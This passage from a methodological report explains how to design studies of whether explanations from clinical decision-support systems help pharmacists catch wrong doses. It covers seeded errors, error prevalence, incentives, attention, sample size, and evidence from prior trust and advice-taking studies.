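The unaided arm shows how many mistakes people would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a diagnostic assistant with 13 family physicians in 260 simulated consultations. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who never saw the suggestion still matched it 38.8% of the time, because the cases were hard,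 so the 55.8% figure alone would overstate over-reliance. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Every arm that includes advice should show the same advice on the same cases. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) did this by pairing explanations of varying quality with the predictions of a single model. Rule traces and SHAP charts usually come from different systems, but the hospital can run SHAP on its rule-based program because SHAP needs only inputs and outputs. The results would apply to SHAP charts of this program and might not hold for SHAP charts of a neural network.

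It is best to assign each pharmacist to only one arm, because someone who has read why low potassium is dangerous will remember it when the explanation is no longer shown. If there are too few pharmacists for this, each can use several versions, with different cases for each version and the order varied between pharmacists, though some carry-over will remain.

A small pilot of the unaided and advice-only arms can reveal design problems before the team pays for the full study. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends piloting without explanations, so that developers can choose explanations that add information people lack. If unaided pharmacists already get nearly every case right, as the physicians did in Liedeker and colleagues' study, the cases are too easy to show any benefit.

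### Step 2: Seed errors from every source

A seeded error is a wrong output that researchers include on purpose. The mix of errors can decide which explanation wins, because a study with only data-entry errors favours rule traces and one with only missing exceptions favours rationales. The hospital should therefore include several sources of error and report the results for each. These examples use the medical programs described earlier:

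| Source | Example | What should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The program uses last week's potassium level | A rule trace that lists the inputs, if the pharmacist has the new result |
| A false rule | The program raises the dose when potassium is low | A domain rationale from a causal model, which would have to claim that low potassium protects the heart |
| A missing exception | The program rules out tetracycline for a child whose infection may be fatal | A domain rationale that names the harm (stained teeth), or an argumentation framework that includes objections |
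| A case outside the system's scope | An infection adviser assesses a patient with a brain tumour | A hierarchy of the diagnoses that the program considered |
| A correct output with a faulty explanation | The dose is right, but the SHAP chart credits a feature that made no difference | Changing that feature and running the program again |

Real malfunctions are a good source of ideas for a user study. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine failures of alerts about medicines. A common cause was a rule that covered forms of a drug that do not reach the rest of the body, such as many skin creams. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* identifies incomplete and outdated allergy records as a major problem. For example, a blank entry may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody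 recorded them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for hospital admissions that also appeared when outpatient staff opened a patient's record.

Some of the failures in Wright and colleagues' series were alerts that failed to appear, a type of error that studies easily miss. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Every participant received a suggestion, so the study could test only whether people followed wrong suggestions. The hospital's study should include some patients for whom the adviser wrongly recommends no change.

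Researchers should put the error where it would arise in practice and let the system generate the output and explanation. To seed a false rule, they would edit both the rule and the causal claim behind it. If they left the correct rationale beside the false rule, pharmacists would notice the contradiction, and rationales would look more useful than they are.

In the first round of their study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) took a shortcut by choosing the AI's suggestions in advance and then calculating explanations to fit them. This gives precise control over the number of errors, but the explanations cannot show what caused an error, because no model produced the suggestions.

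Cases that pair a correct output with a faulty explanation test whether people reject good advice because the reason given for it is bad. These cases belong mainly in the rationale and post-hoc arms, since a rule trace is less likely to misstate what the program did. The best response is to keep the recommended dose and report the faulty explanation, so the screen must let pharmacists do both.

Two or three specialists who are not participants should confirm which doses are wrong, without seeing the explanations. The correct cases should be about as difficult as the wrong ones, or pharmacists may reject outputs simply because the patient is complicated. Errors that everyone or no one catches in the pilot should be replaced, because they cannot show a difference between arms.

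### Step 3: Set a realistic error rate

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent" (a rise in bias, c, in signal detection theory), but their ability to tell targets from other images (sensitivity, d′) did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift in bias was very large, at 1.80 standard deviations, but this is probably an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

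Even a moderate rise in c can make reviewers miss many more wrong doses. Suppose reviewers reject 70% of wrong doses and 10% of correct ones. If c rises by 0.5 and d′ stays the same, they reject only 51% of the wrong doses and 4% of the correct ones.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote among seven students missed slightly more.

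All these experiments used images, so the effect on reviewing drug doses may be larger or smaller. But if the error rate affects bias but not sensitivity, a study in which 25% of the doses are wrong can give a fair estimate of d′ while overstating how many errors pharmacists would catch on a ward where 2% are wrong. Using the ward's rate would avoid this, but each pharmacist would need to review 500 doses to see ten errors. A sensible compromise is to run the main study at about 25%, then test the best explanation against advice alone in a longer study at the ward's rate.

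The error rate should not go much higher than 25%. A review cited in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found that automated aids tend to stop helping people when the aids' accuracy falls below about 70%.

The order of the cases also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The system's first ten suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Starting with correct outputs is realistic because staff will probably have seen an established system give good advice many times.

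Feedback can also change vigilance. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in bias when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 20% of the cells that workers classified were cancerous. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the images used for feedback were cancerous than when 20% were. The hospital should therefore give feedback during the study only if pharmacists get it at work, and any practice cases should resemble its normal training.

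Instructions have a similar effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. The hospital should introduce the system to participants in the same words it would use on the ward. At the end, it can ask pharmacists what share of the doses they think were wrong. If most give a figure far above the real one, they probably treated the study as a search for mistakes.

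### Step 4: Recruit people who do the job and match their conditions

The participants should be pharmacists who check such doses, both new and experienced. In the mammography study, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, less than half the rate of the most experienced. Paid online participants can test whether the wording is clear, but most do not know how potassium affects the heart, so they would miss a false rule about it with almost any explanation.

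Time pressure should also match that of the ward. The physicians in Cusacovich and colleagues' study worked at home in a quiet place, which made the conditions uniform but removed the interruptions of a clinic. In quiet conditions, people may read a rationale they would skip at work. The hospital can time some real reviews first, then give participants the same number of cases per hour.

If the real system produces many unimportant alerts, the study should include them too. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites studies in which clinicians overrode 62% to 95% of alerts. People who have learned to dismiss most alerts may read explanations less carefully than people who see only a few important ones.

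Payment deserves more thought than it usually gets. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by online workers. Researchers offered a fixed payment plus a bonus in 47 of them and only a fixed payment in 41. Most gave no reason for the amount.

A bonus for accuracy can discourage oversight. If 90% of the outputs are correct, a reviewer who accepts everything earns 90% of the maximum bonus without reading anything. A better scheme reflects the harm that each mistake would do. Suppose a reviewer loses k points for accepting a wrong dose and one point for rejecting a correct one, and believes that a dose is wrong with probability p. Rejecting it is worthwhile when:

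> k × p > 1 − p, which means p > 1 ÷ (k + 1)

If missing an error and rejecting a correct dose carry equal penalties, participants should reject a dose only when it is more likely wrong than right. If missing an error loses four points and rejecting a correct dose loses one, they should reject any dose with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If many participants still accept every output, or finish much faster than pharmacists do on the ward, the incentives or the workload are probably unrealistic.

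### Step 5: Record first judgements and attention

If pharmacists choose a dose before they see the advice, researchers can tell whether the advice corrected a mistake or caused one. But answering first can change how people behave. A hospital that plans to show the advice immediately could therefore ask only a random half of each arm for first judgements, and check whether the two halves differ. Researchers can also use the unaided arm to estimate what people would have chosen without the advice.

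Researchers also need to know whether participants read the explanations. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a few participants had not noticed them.

Spillner and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They asked online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, and analysed data from 283 of them. Each participant judged 15 students, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI, which was correct for 11 of the 15. Some participants saw no explanation, while others were shown which facts had mattered most, either highlighted in the student's data, plotted in a bar chart or described in text.

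Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers had hidden in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this hidden one.

The 87% probably overstates how often people ignored explanations, because the hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Participants spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, so they were not simply careless. But if reviewers stop reading explanations whenever the AI agrees with them, the explanations can't help them catch errors they share with the AI.

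The format also affected what people did. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting had no clear effect, although all three formats gave the same information. Among people with no experience of AI, text led 76.7% to switch when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so it persuaded them but hardly helped them tell whether the AI was right. The hospital should therefore keep the layout and length of its explanations as similar as possible across arms, or a rationale might do better only because it is a longer piece of text.

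*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* treats the use of explanations as an outcome in its own right, which seems sensible. The software can log when a pharmacist opens an explanation and how long it stays on the screen. Questions about the content of the explanations should wait until after the last case, because asking earlier would encourage pharmacists to read them more closely.

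Reading time is a poor measure of how well people are working. In Spillner and colleagues' study, final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on hard cases. Excluding fast readers from the main analysis would be a mistake, since the hospital will have them too. If hardly anyone opens the explanations, the study has tested whether people use them, but it cannot show whether they help people who read them.

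### Step 6: Fix the sample size and analysis in advance

Researchers usually plan for 5% significance and 80% power. This means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For two equal arms and a standardised difference d:

> people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²
>
> d = 0.09: 15.7 ÷ 0.0081 ≈ 1,940
>
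> d = 0.52: 15.7 ÷ 0.2704 ≈ 58

The value 0.52 is right for comparing explained advice with no advice. A study that used it to plan a comparison of explained advice with unexplained advice would recruit 58 people per arm. If the true difference were 0.09, that study would have about an 8% chance of detecting it.

**Having each person review more cases** makes individual scores less noisy, which increases d. Few hospitals could find even 100 pharmacists per arm, but each pharmacist can review many doses. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, illustrate this with a large word-recognition experiment. The same effect had a d of 0.19 when each person's averages came from a total of 20 words, and 0.87 when they came from all 420.

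The variance of a person's average score is proportional to:

> ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m

Here m is the number of cases, and ρ is the share of the variation in single answers that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the values of 0.09 and 0.52 come from studies with ten cases per person:

| Cases per person | People per arm, small effect (d = 0.09 at ten cases) | People per arm, larger effect (d = 0.52 at ten cases) |
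|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,940 | 58 |
| 20 | 1,480 | 44 |
| 40 | 1,250 | 37 |
| Unlimited | 1,020 | 31 |

Each extra case per participant helps less than the one before, because more cases do not remove the differences between people. Only wrong outputs count as cases for the detection rate, so a pharmacist who reviews 40 doses, 10 of them wrong, contributes 10 cases.

Researchers can sometimes plan for an effect larger than 0.09. For example, the hospital might decide that explanations are worthwhile only if they raise the detection rate from 50% to 70%, which is a d of about 0.4 for a single answer. With ten wrong doses per person and ρ at 0.1, the formulas give about 19 pharmacists per arm, before allowing for differences between cases.

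**Cases as a sample.** Differences between cases matter because the hospital wants to know about future errors, not just the ones in the study. If three of the ten wrong doses happen to involve an outdated potassium level, rule traces may look excellent, even though they might show no benefit with another ten errors.

Suppose a rule trace raises detection by 10 percentage points on average, but its effect varies between errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten errors, the choice of errors alone gives the estimated average effect a standard error of 20 ÷ √10, or 6.3 points. Even with an unlimited number of pharmacists, the study's power would be only about 35%. With 40 errors, it could reach about 89%. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that the number of cases generally limits power in this way when everyone responds to the same set.

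The hospital could prepare 40 wrong and 120 correct doses, but show each pharmacist only a random 10 of the wrong ones and 30 of the correct ones. The analysis should then use a mixed-effects model that treats both people and cases as samples and allows the effect of the explanation to differ between cases. Simulations based on the pilot can show how many people and cases this requires.

The analysis should examine correct and wrong outputs separately, then test whether the explanation affected people's responses to the two differently. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is a good example. Explanations raised the share of people following correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share overriding wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. The effect on following advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice (p = 0.387), so the paper warns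 against concluding that explanations made people more discerning.

**Preregistration.** Before collecting data, researchers should publish a dated plan with the main outcome, the comparisons, the sample size and the rules for excluding people. Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, and one may look significant by chance. The hospital could limit its main analysis to comparing each of the three explanations with advice alone. Dividing the 5% significance level among these three tests would require about a third more people.

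Haag's meta-analysis gives a reason to be strict about study design. The benefit of explanations over advice alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the smaller effect was not statistically significant. The problems included unclear randomisation, excluding people after assigning them to arms, and no published plan. The hospital should report the range of effects consistent with its data, since a non-significant result from a small study is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

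### A checklist for published studies

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Did one arm get the same advice without an explanation? | The study compares explained advice only with no advice, or has no comparison at all |
| Did participants see wrong outputs, and where did the errors come from? | All the outputs were correct, or all the errors were of one type |
| Does the study report both detection and false rejection? | It reports only accuracy, agreement, satisfaction or trust |
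| How often was the system wrong, and what did participants know about this? | Half the outputs were wrong, or participants knew they were looking for mistakes |
| Would the participants do this job, under similar pressure? | Volunteers judged medical cases with no time limit and no cost for mistakes |
| Did people read the explanations? | The researchers did not record it |
| Were there enough people and enough cases? | Many people judged a handful of cases, and the analysis treats only the people as a sample |
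| Did the researchers publish their plan first and keep to it? | They excluded many people afterwards, or the main result comes from an unplanned analysis |

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that shows how to use the list. Ten novices and ten experts tried three types of explanation in a program for building machine-learning models. At least 80% completed each task, and most found the explanations useful. This is reasonable evidence that people can operate the software, which the study partly aimed to test.

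As evidence about oversight, the study fails on the first three questions. Everyone received explanations, the tasks did not involve accepting or rejecting outputs, and the other main measures were questionnaires about satisfaction and trust. The paper's claim that explanations improved users' confidence also needs a comparison with people who worked without explanations. The trust scores are uncertain too, because the trust questionnaire had a reliability of 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.7.

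## Whether knowledge-based explanations raise trust and acceptance

The builders of the first medical expert systems worried more that doctors would ignore good advice than that they would rely on the systems too much. MYCIN was never used routinely in hospitals, and its developers hoped that better explanations would make doctors more willing to accept later systems. Much of the research on explanations from explicit knowledge therefore measures trust and acceptance. It provides reasonable evidence that explanations make people more willing to follow advice, but little evidence that they help people choose which advice to follow.

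### What physicians wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about programs that give clinical advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 taught at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby. They rated 15 possible requirements on a scale that ran from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the averages:

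| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

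The physicians put explanation first and did not insist on perfect accuracy. These answers are consistent, since a doctor who expects a program to be wrong sometimes needs a way to tell when it is. But Teach and Shortliffe were mainly interested in acceptance. They recommended explanations that are "understandable and persuasive", and concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

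The survey only weakly supports that prediction, because the respondents saw no advice, with or without an explanation. Only 41% of the physicians outside the course returned the questionnaire, and everyone surveyed had some link to Stanford or its course. The ranking is probably more reliable, because it varied little between types of physician. The physicians who answered again after the course rated the requirements higher overall but kept them in the same order.

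### Why domain rationales persuade

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested whether explanations change what people believe. In a laboratory, 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system offered rule traces, domain rationales (Ye and Johnson's "justifications") and strategy explanations, which describe its plan for working through the problem. The explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and the domain rationales changed their attitudes most.

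The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument suggests why. In this model, a claim rests on data, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing shows why the warrant deserves belief. MYCIN's tetracycline rule fits the model neatly:

| Part of the argument | Example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Do not give this patient tetracycline | Everyone |
| Data | The patient is six | Readers of a rule trace |
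| Warrant | Do not give tetracycline to children under eight | Readers of a rule trace |
| Backing | The drug discolours growing teeth | Readers of a domain rationale |

A rationale like those XPLAIN generated gives a doctor who doubts a rule a new reason to accept it, but a trace does not.

The study included only twenty auditors and examined changes in their beliefs, not whether they made better decisions. Ye and Johnson expect the result to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. But a convincing rationale for a wrong conclusion could do the most harm in these fields, because the mistake may go unnoticed.

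The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* also reports that acceptance may depend on whether a system gives rationales. Rationales even raised ratings of qualities they had not changed, such as ease of use. A good rating may therefore reflect a general liking for the program, so treating each questionnaire item as a separate finding is risky.

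### When people consult an explanation

Users often have to ask for an explanation, and many do not. Dhaliwal and Benbasat's framework, in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, lists three factors that may affect whether users ask: their expertise, the type of explanation, and how much they agree with the system. It also separates possible effects on people's use of explanations, their learning, their perceptions of the system and their decisions. Trust is one of the perceptions, so a study can measure a rise in trust without measuring any effect on decisions.

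The framework also distinguishes explanations by when they appear. A digitalis adviser could explain why potassium matters while the pharmacist is entering the potassium level (feedforward), or explain the dose after recommending it (feedback). Feedforward explanations seem less likely to persuade a pharmacist to accept a wrong dose, because the program hasn't recommended a dose yet. They might also help the pharmacist notice an outdated potassium level before the program uses it.

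In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the experiments available by 1999, most of them on knowledge-based systems. They concluded that explanations matter to people when something about the system's output seems odd, when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. Well-designed explanations improved performance and learning, and gave people a better opinion of the system. But people did not use explanations that took too much effort to reach, and the dissertation on expert systems suggests that even a single keystroke may be too much.

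This is a problem for oversight because, when a wrong dose looks normal, the pharmacist has no reason to open the explanation that would reveal last week's potassium level. If the dose looks odd, the pharmacist is already thinking of rejecting it when they open the explanation, and a persuasive rationale may then sway them either way.

Gregor and Benbasat recommend displaying explanations automatically where this is not too intrusive. Doing so deals with the first problem but exposes more people to persuasion. For a digitalis adviser, it might be better to display the inputs and their dates automatically, since these are easy to check, and show the longer rationale only when the user clicks for it.

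### Rules and examples in advice about insulin

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested two types of explanation for advice that was sometimes wrong. Participants with no special knowledge of diabetes imagined helping a patient choose an insulin dose before a meal. A fictional system used factors such as planned exercise, sleep and temperature to advise a higher or lower dose than usual. One group saw the rule behind the advice, another saw a similar past situation as an example, and a third saw no explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study did not test a program that generates them.

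A first experiment tested how well 45 people understood the system. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw rules were better at identifying which factor had decided the advice and felt that they understood the system better, but they were no better at predicting its advice in new situations. How well people thought they understood the system did not correlate significantly with their performance on either test.

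A second experiment tested the decisions of 45 other people. Some of the system's rules now had the wrong thresholds. For example, planned exercise should have lowered the dose if it lasted more than 17 minutes, but the system lowered it only for exercise of more than 20 minutes. Participants practised on 18 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. The system was wrong in six of these, so they knew it made mistakes. They then decided 30 more cases.

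Rule-based and example-based explanations both made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. The effect on following advice was clear for examples (p < 0.001) but borderline for rules (p = 0.049), where it depended on excluding one person who had followed the advice only a third of the time.

People who were given explanations made slightly more correct decisions, but persuasion alone would be expected to produce this gain. The system was right in two thirds of cases. If someone accepts three more pieces of advice without judging them any better, about two will be right and one wrong, for a net gain of one correct decision. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real improvement in judgement, but it provides no evidence of one.

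van der Waa and colleagues did not measure trust directly, because they consider it hard to define and measure. They did ask people how accurate the system was. The average estimate was 74.8%, although the true figure was 66.7%. In the first experiment the system was always right, and the average estimate was 75.2%. The comparison is not quite fair, since people in the first experiment got no feedback, but it suggests that people's impressions of accuracy can be a poor guide to the real figure.

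Several participants said that the explanations were useful but lacked a causal reason. A lay reader who sees only the rule cannot check whether its threshold is right. A causal reason might not have helped much here either, because a reader can understand why exercise lowers the need for insulin without knowing whether the limit should be 17 or 20 minutes.

### Health workers and ontology-based explanations

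In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) studied people whose work was closer to the real job. They analysed the answers of 28 healthcare workers recruited online, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read the medical histories of two patients and estimated each one's chance of having a heart attack in the near future. They then saw a neural network's prediction and could revise their estimate. For one patient but not the other, they also saw an explanation from Doctor XAI, which uses a medical ontology to choose comparison cases. The explanation highlighted the past diagnoses that had mattered most to the prediction and missing ones that would have changed it.

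Weight of advice measures how far people moved from their first estimate towards the prediction, as a share of the distance between the two. The median was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one (p = 0.002). The network always predicted a heart attack, which counted as 100%, so someone who first estimated 40% and had a weight of 0.31 would have ended at about 59%. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so someone who moved away from the prediction would also get a positive score.

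Neither stated trust (p = 0.88) nor intention to use the system (p = 0.08) differed significantly. Most participants were dissatisfied with the explanation, and one doctor complained that it turned the decision into "a lengthy and arduous process". Participants still took more notice of the advice when it came with an explanation, an effect that a trust questionnaire alone would have missed.

Panigutti and colleagues chose only cases that the network had predicted correctly, so moving towards 100% was always an improvement for participants. The results therefore don't show whether participants judged the explanation to be sound or would have moved just as far towards a false alarm. The researchers raise the possibility of automation bias and suggest testing wrong predictions next.

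### Trust among people at work

Larger studies of clinicians show that trust depends heavily on whether they already agree with the system. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians rated their trust in an AI's diagnoses of skin images, first without explanations and in a later phase with them. Trust rose by an average of 17.5%, though familiarity with the system may explain part of the rise. Across both phases, the average rating was 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed.

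Trusting a system because its answer matches your own offers no protection when both answers are wrong. The clinicians' trust also did not change when the system reported uncertainty about a diagnosis, although reviewers who adjust their trust to each case should have trusted those diagnoses less.

Interviews with doctors and nurses in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) give a similar impression. Seven of the clinicians wanted explanations that fitted their own way of thinking, and one senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Only four mentioned the value of a plausible explanation that could support or challenge their view. Explanations built from expert knowledge will fit what experts think, so clinicians may welcome them even when they misrepresent the model's reasons, as the edited LIME arguments about fainting did.

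Studies of industrial operators mostly concern AI that is not knowledge-based. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* reports that badly designed output can make operators trust a system too much or become too cautious. An average trust score could hide both problems, since the high and low scores would cancel out. The paper also reports that greater automation reduced operators' workload, but also their ability to respond quickly and accurately to unusual situations.

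In *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues worked with 14 control room operators at two industrial sites. Their methods included asking operators to compare explanations and predict a model's output. Working with operators is more realistic than testing online volunteers, but preferences and predictions measure oversight only indirectly. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) examined trust, task load and performance in cybersecurity. Their results led them to question how effective current explanations are for decisions that depend on specialist knowledge.

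### Trust, responsibility and a system that is often wrong

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) studied how explanations might lead people to accept wrong advice. The researchers asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

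On average, participants changed one right answer to a wrong one by following wrong advice and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers by following right advice, so the advice left them slightly worse off.

Afterwards, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent they thought it was (competence-based trust) and how far it was responsible for the outcome. People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and assigned it more responsibility, and both of these went with abandoning more right answers. Transparency also had a direct link with abandoning fewer. Adding up the standardised links gives the overall association:

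> direct link: −0.255
> through trust: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211
> through responsibility: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217
> total: −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

People may plausibly check less carefully when they feel that the AI is responsible, which matters in a hospital where a pharmacist has to sign for each dose. But the experiment is weaker evidence for this than these figures suggest, because the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility after the task, so people may have rated the AI as competent because they had followed it.

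The explanations themselves had little measurable effect. Seeing one correlated only 0.10 with trust and 0.11 with abandoning right answers, both below the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance with 200 people. Transparency's total association with correcting wrong answers (0.174) was almost the same as with abandoning right ones (0.173), although Matschak and colleagues argue that it encourages bad changes of mind more readily than good ones. Their results fit a simpler account, in which people who find an AI transparent follow it more, whether it is right or wrong.

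### When greater acceptance is worth having

The main experiments compare as follows:

| Study | Stated trust or belief | Advice-taking | Correct decisions | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Johnson | Rose, most with rationales | Advice became more acceptable | Not the outcome studied | Correctness hard to verify in this field |
| van der Waa and colleagues | Not measured directly | Rose | No significant change | A third of cases |
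| Panigutti and colleagues | No significant change | Rose | Not tested separately, as all advice was right | None |
| Matschak and colleagues (SHAP) | No clear effect of explanations | No clear effect of explanations | No clear effect of explanations | Half of cases |

Whether it is good for reviewers to accept more of an AI's advice depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose an explanation makes them accept an extra 10% of the right outputs and an extra 10% of the wrong ones. If 90 outputs in 100 are right, they accept nine more right ones and one more wrong one. That is a net benefit unless accepting a wrong output does more than nine times the harm of rejecting a right one. If only 50 are right, they accept five more of each and gain nothing, assuming the two mistakes are equally harmful.

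This arithmetic also supports the case for persuading users. Advice can't protect patients if nobody follows it, and a system that is usually right can do a lot of good even if its users never learn to spot its errors. The health workers' study is the best evidence for this view. When warnings came without an explanation, at least half of the participants did not change their estimates at all, although every warning was correct. One nurse thought that such a tool could help nurses justify keeping a patient in hospital when doctors wanted to send them home.

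This is a good argument for explaining a system when someone has already measured its accuracy on similar patients and its users are known to ignore good advice. It gives little reason to treat acceptance as the goal, because the benefit comes from the system's accuracy, and a persuasive explanation makes users more likely to accept wrong outputs too. If the aim is only to get people to follow a reliable system more often, showing them how often it has been right is simpler and more honest.

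A fall in trust can also be a good result. Suppose a digitalis adviser shows a pharmacist a rule that raises the dose when potassium is low. The pharmacist rejects the dose and rates the system as less trustworthy than before. The explanation has exposed a dangerous rule, although the lower rating makes the explanation look like a failure. Unchanged trust would be more worrying, because the pharmacist might not have read the rule or noticed the error.

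It is harder to say how far the distrust should spread. The pharmacist can see from the rule that it affects patients with low potassium, so they can be especially careful with those patients and keep using the rest of the advice. But the same people probably wrote the other rules, so it is reasonable to trust those somewhat less until someone has checked them. A study could measure how far distrust spreads by adding one bad rule and recording how much pharmacists trust the advice, and how much of it they accept, before and after they see the rule. It would record these separately for advice on potassium and on unrelated topics.

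## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explanations can make people more willing to follow advice, but a hospital that relies on pharmacists to stop wrong doses needs to know whether explanations also help them notice the errors. The broadest evidence is Haag's meta-analysis, which combined 33 studies from 27 articles. The estimated effect was 0.52 standard deviations for explained advice compared with no advice, but only 0.09 for explained advice compared with advice alone. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the latter estimate was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

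An effect of 0.09 is very small. If participants' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it amounts to about one extra correct decision in 110. When Haag removed five outlying results, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average hardly changed, so the small average does not seem to be mainly the result of very good and very bad explanations cancelling out.

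The meta-analysis found pooled effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with no significant differences between them. These were mostly post-hoc explanations of learned models. The meta-analysis did not test rule traces or proofs, and it counted anchors, the explanations most like rules, as counterfactuals. It measured the share of correct decisions, which can rise even when people catch fewer errors.

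### Separating right advice from wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, kept the two apart. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each, with five possible drugs per case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They did this once on their own and again after seeing a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time. About half of the students also saw the model's written reasoning. The table gives the average probability that students finally assigned to the right drug:

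| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Right advice was much more common than wrong advice, so explanations helped on average:

> net gain = 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. But a system may fail most often on unusual patients, who may also be the sickest. Suppose an error costs k times as much in a case where the advice was wrong. The net gain disappears when:

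> 0.73 × 6.3 = k × 0.27 × 4.9
>
> k = 4.60 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 3.5

If errors in those cases were more than about 3.5 times as serious as errors in the other cases, the explanations did more harm than good. This threshold is uncertain because another draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports differences of +4.3 and −4.6 points for the same experiment, which would give a net gain of about 1.9 points and a threshold of about 2.5.

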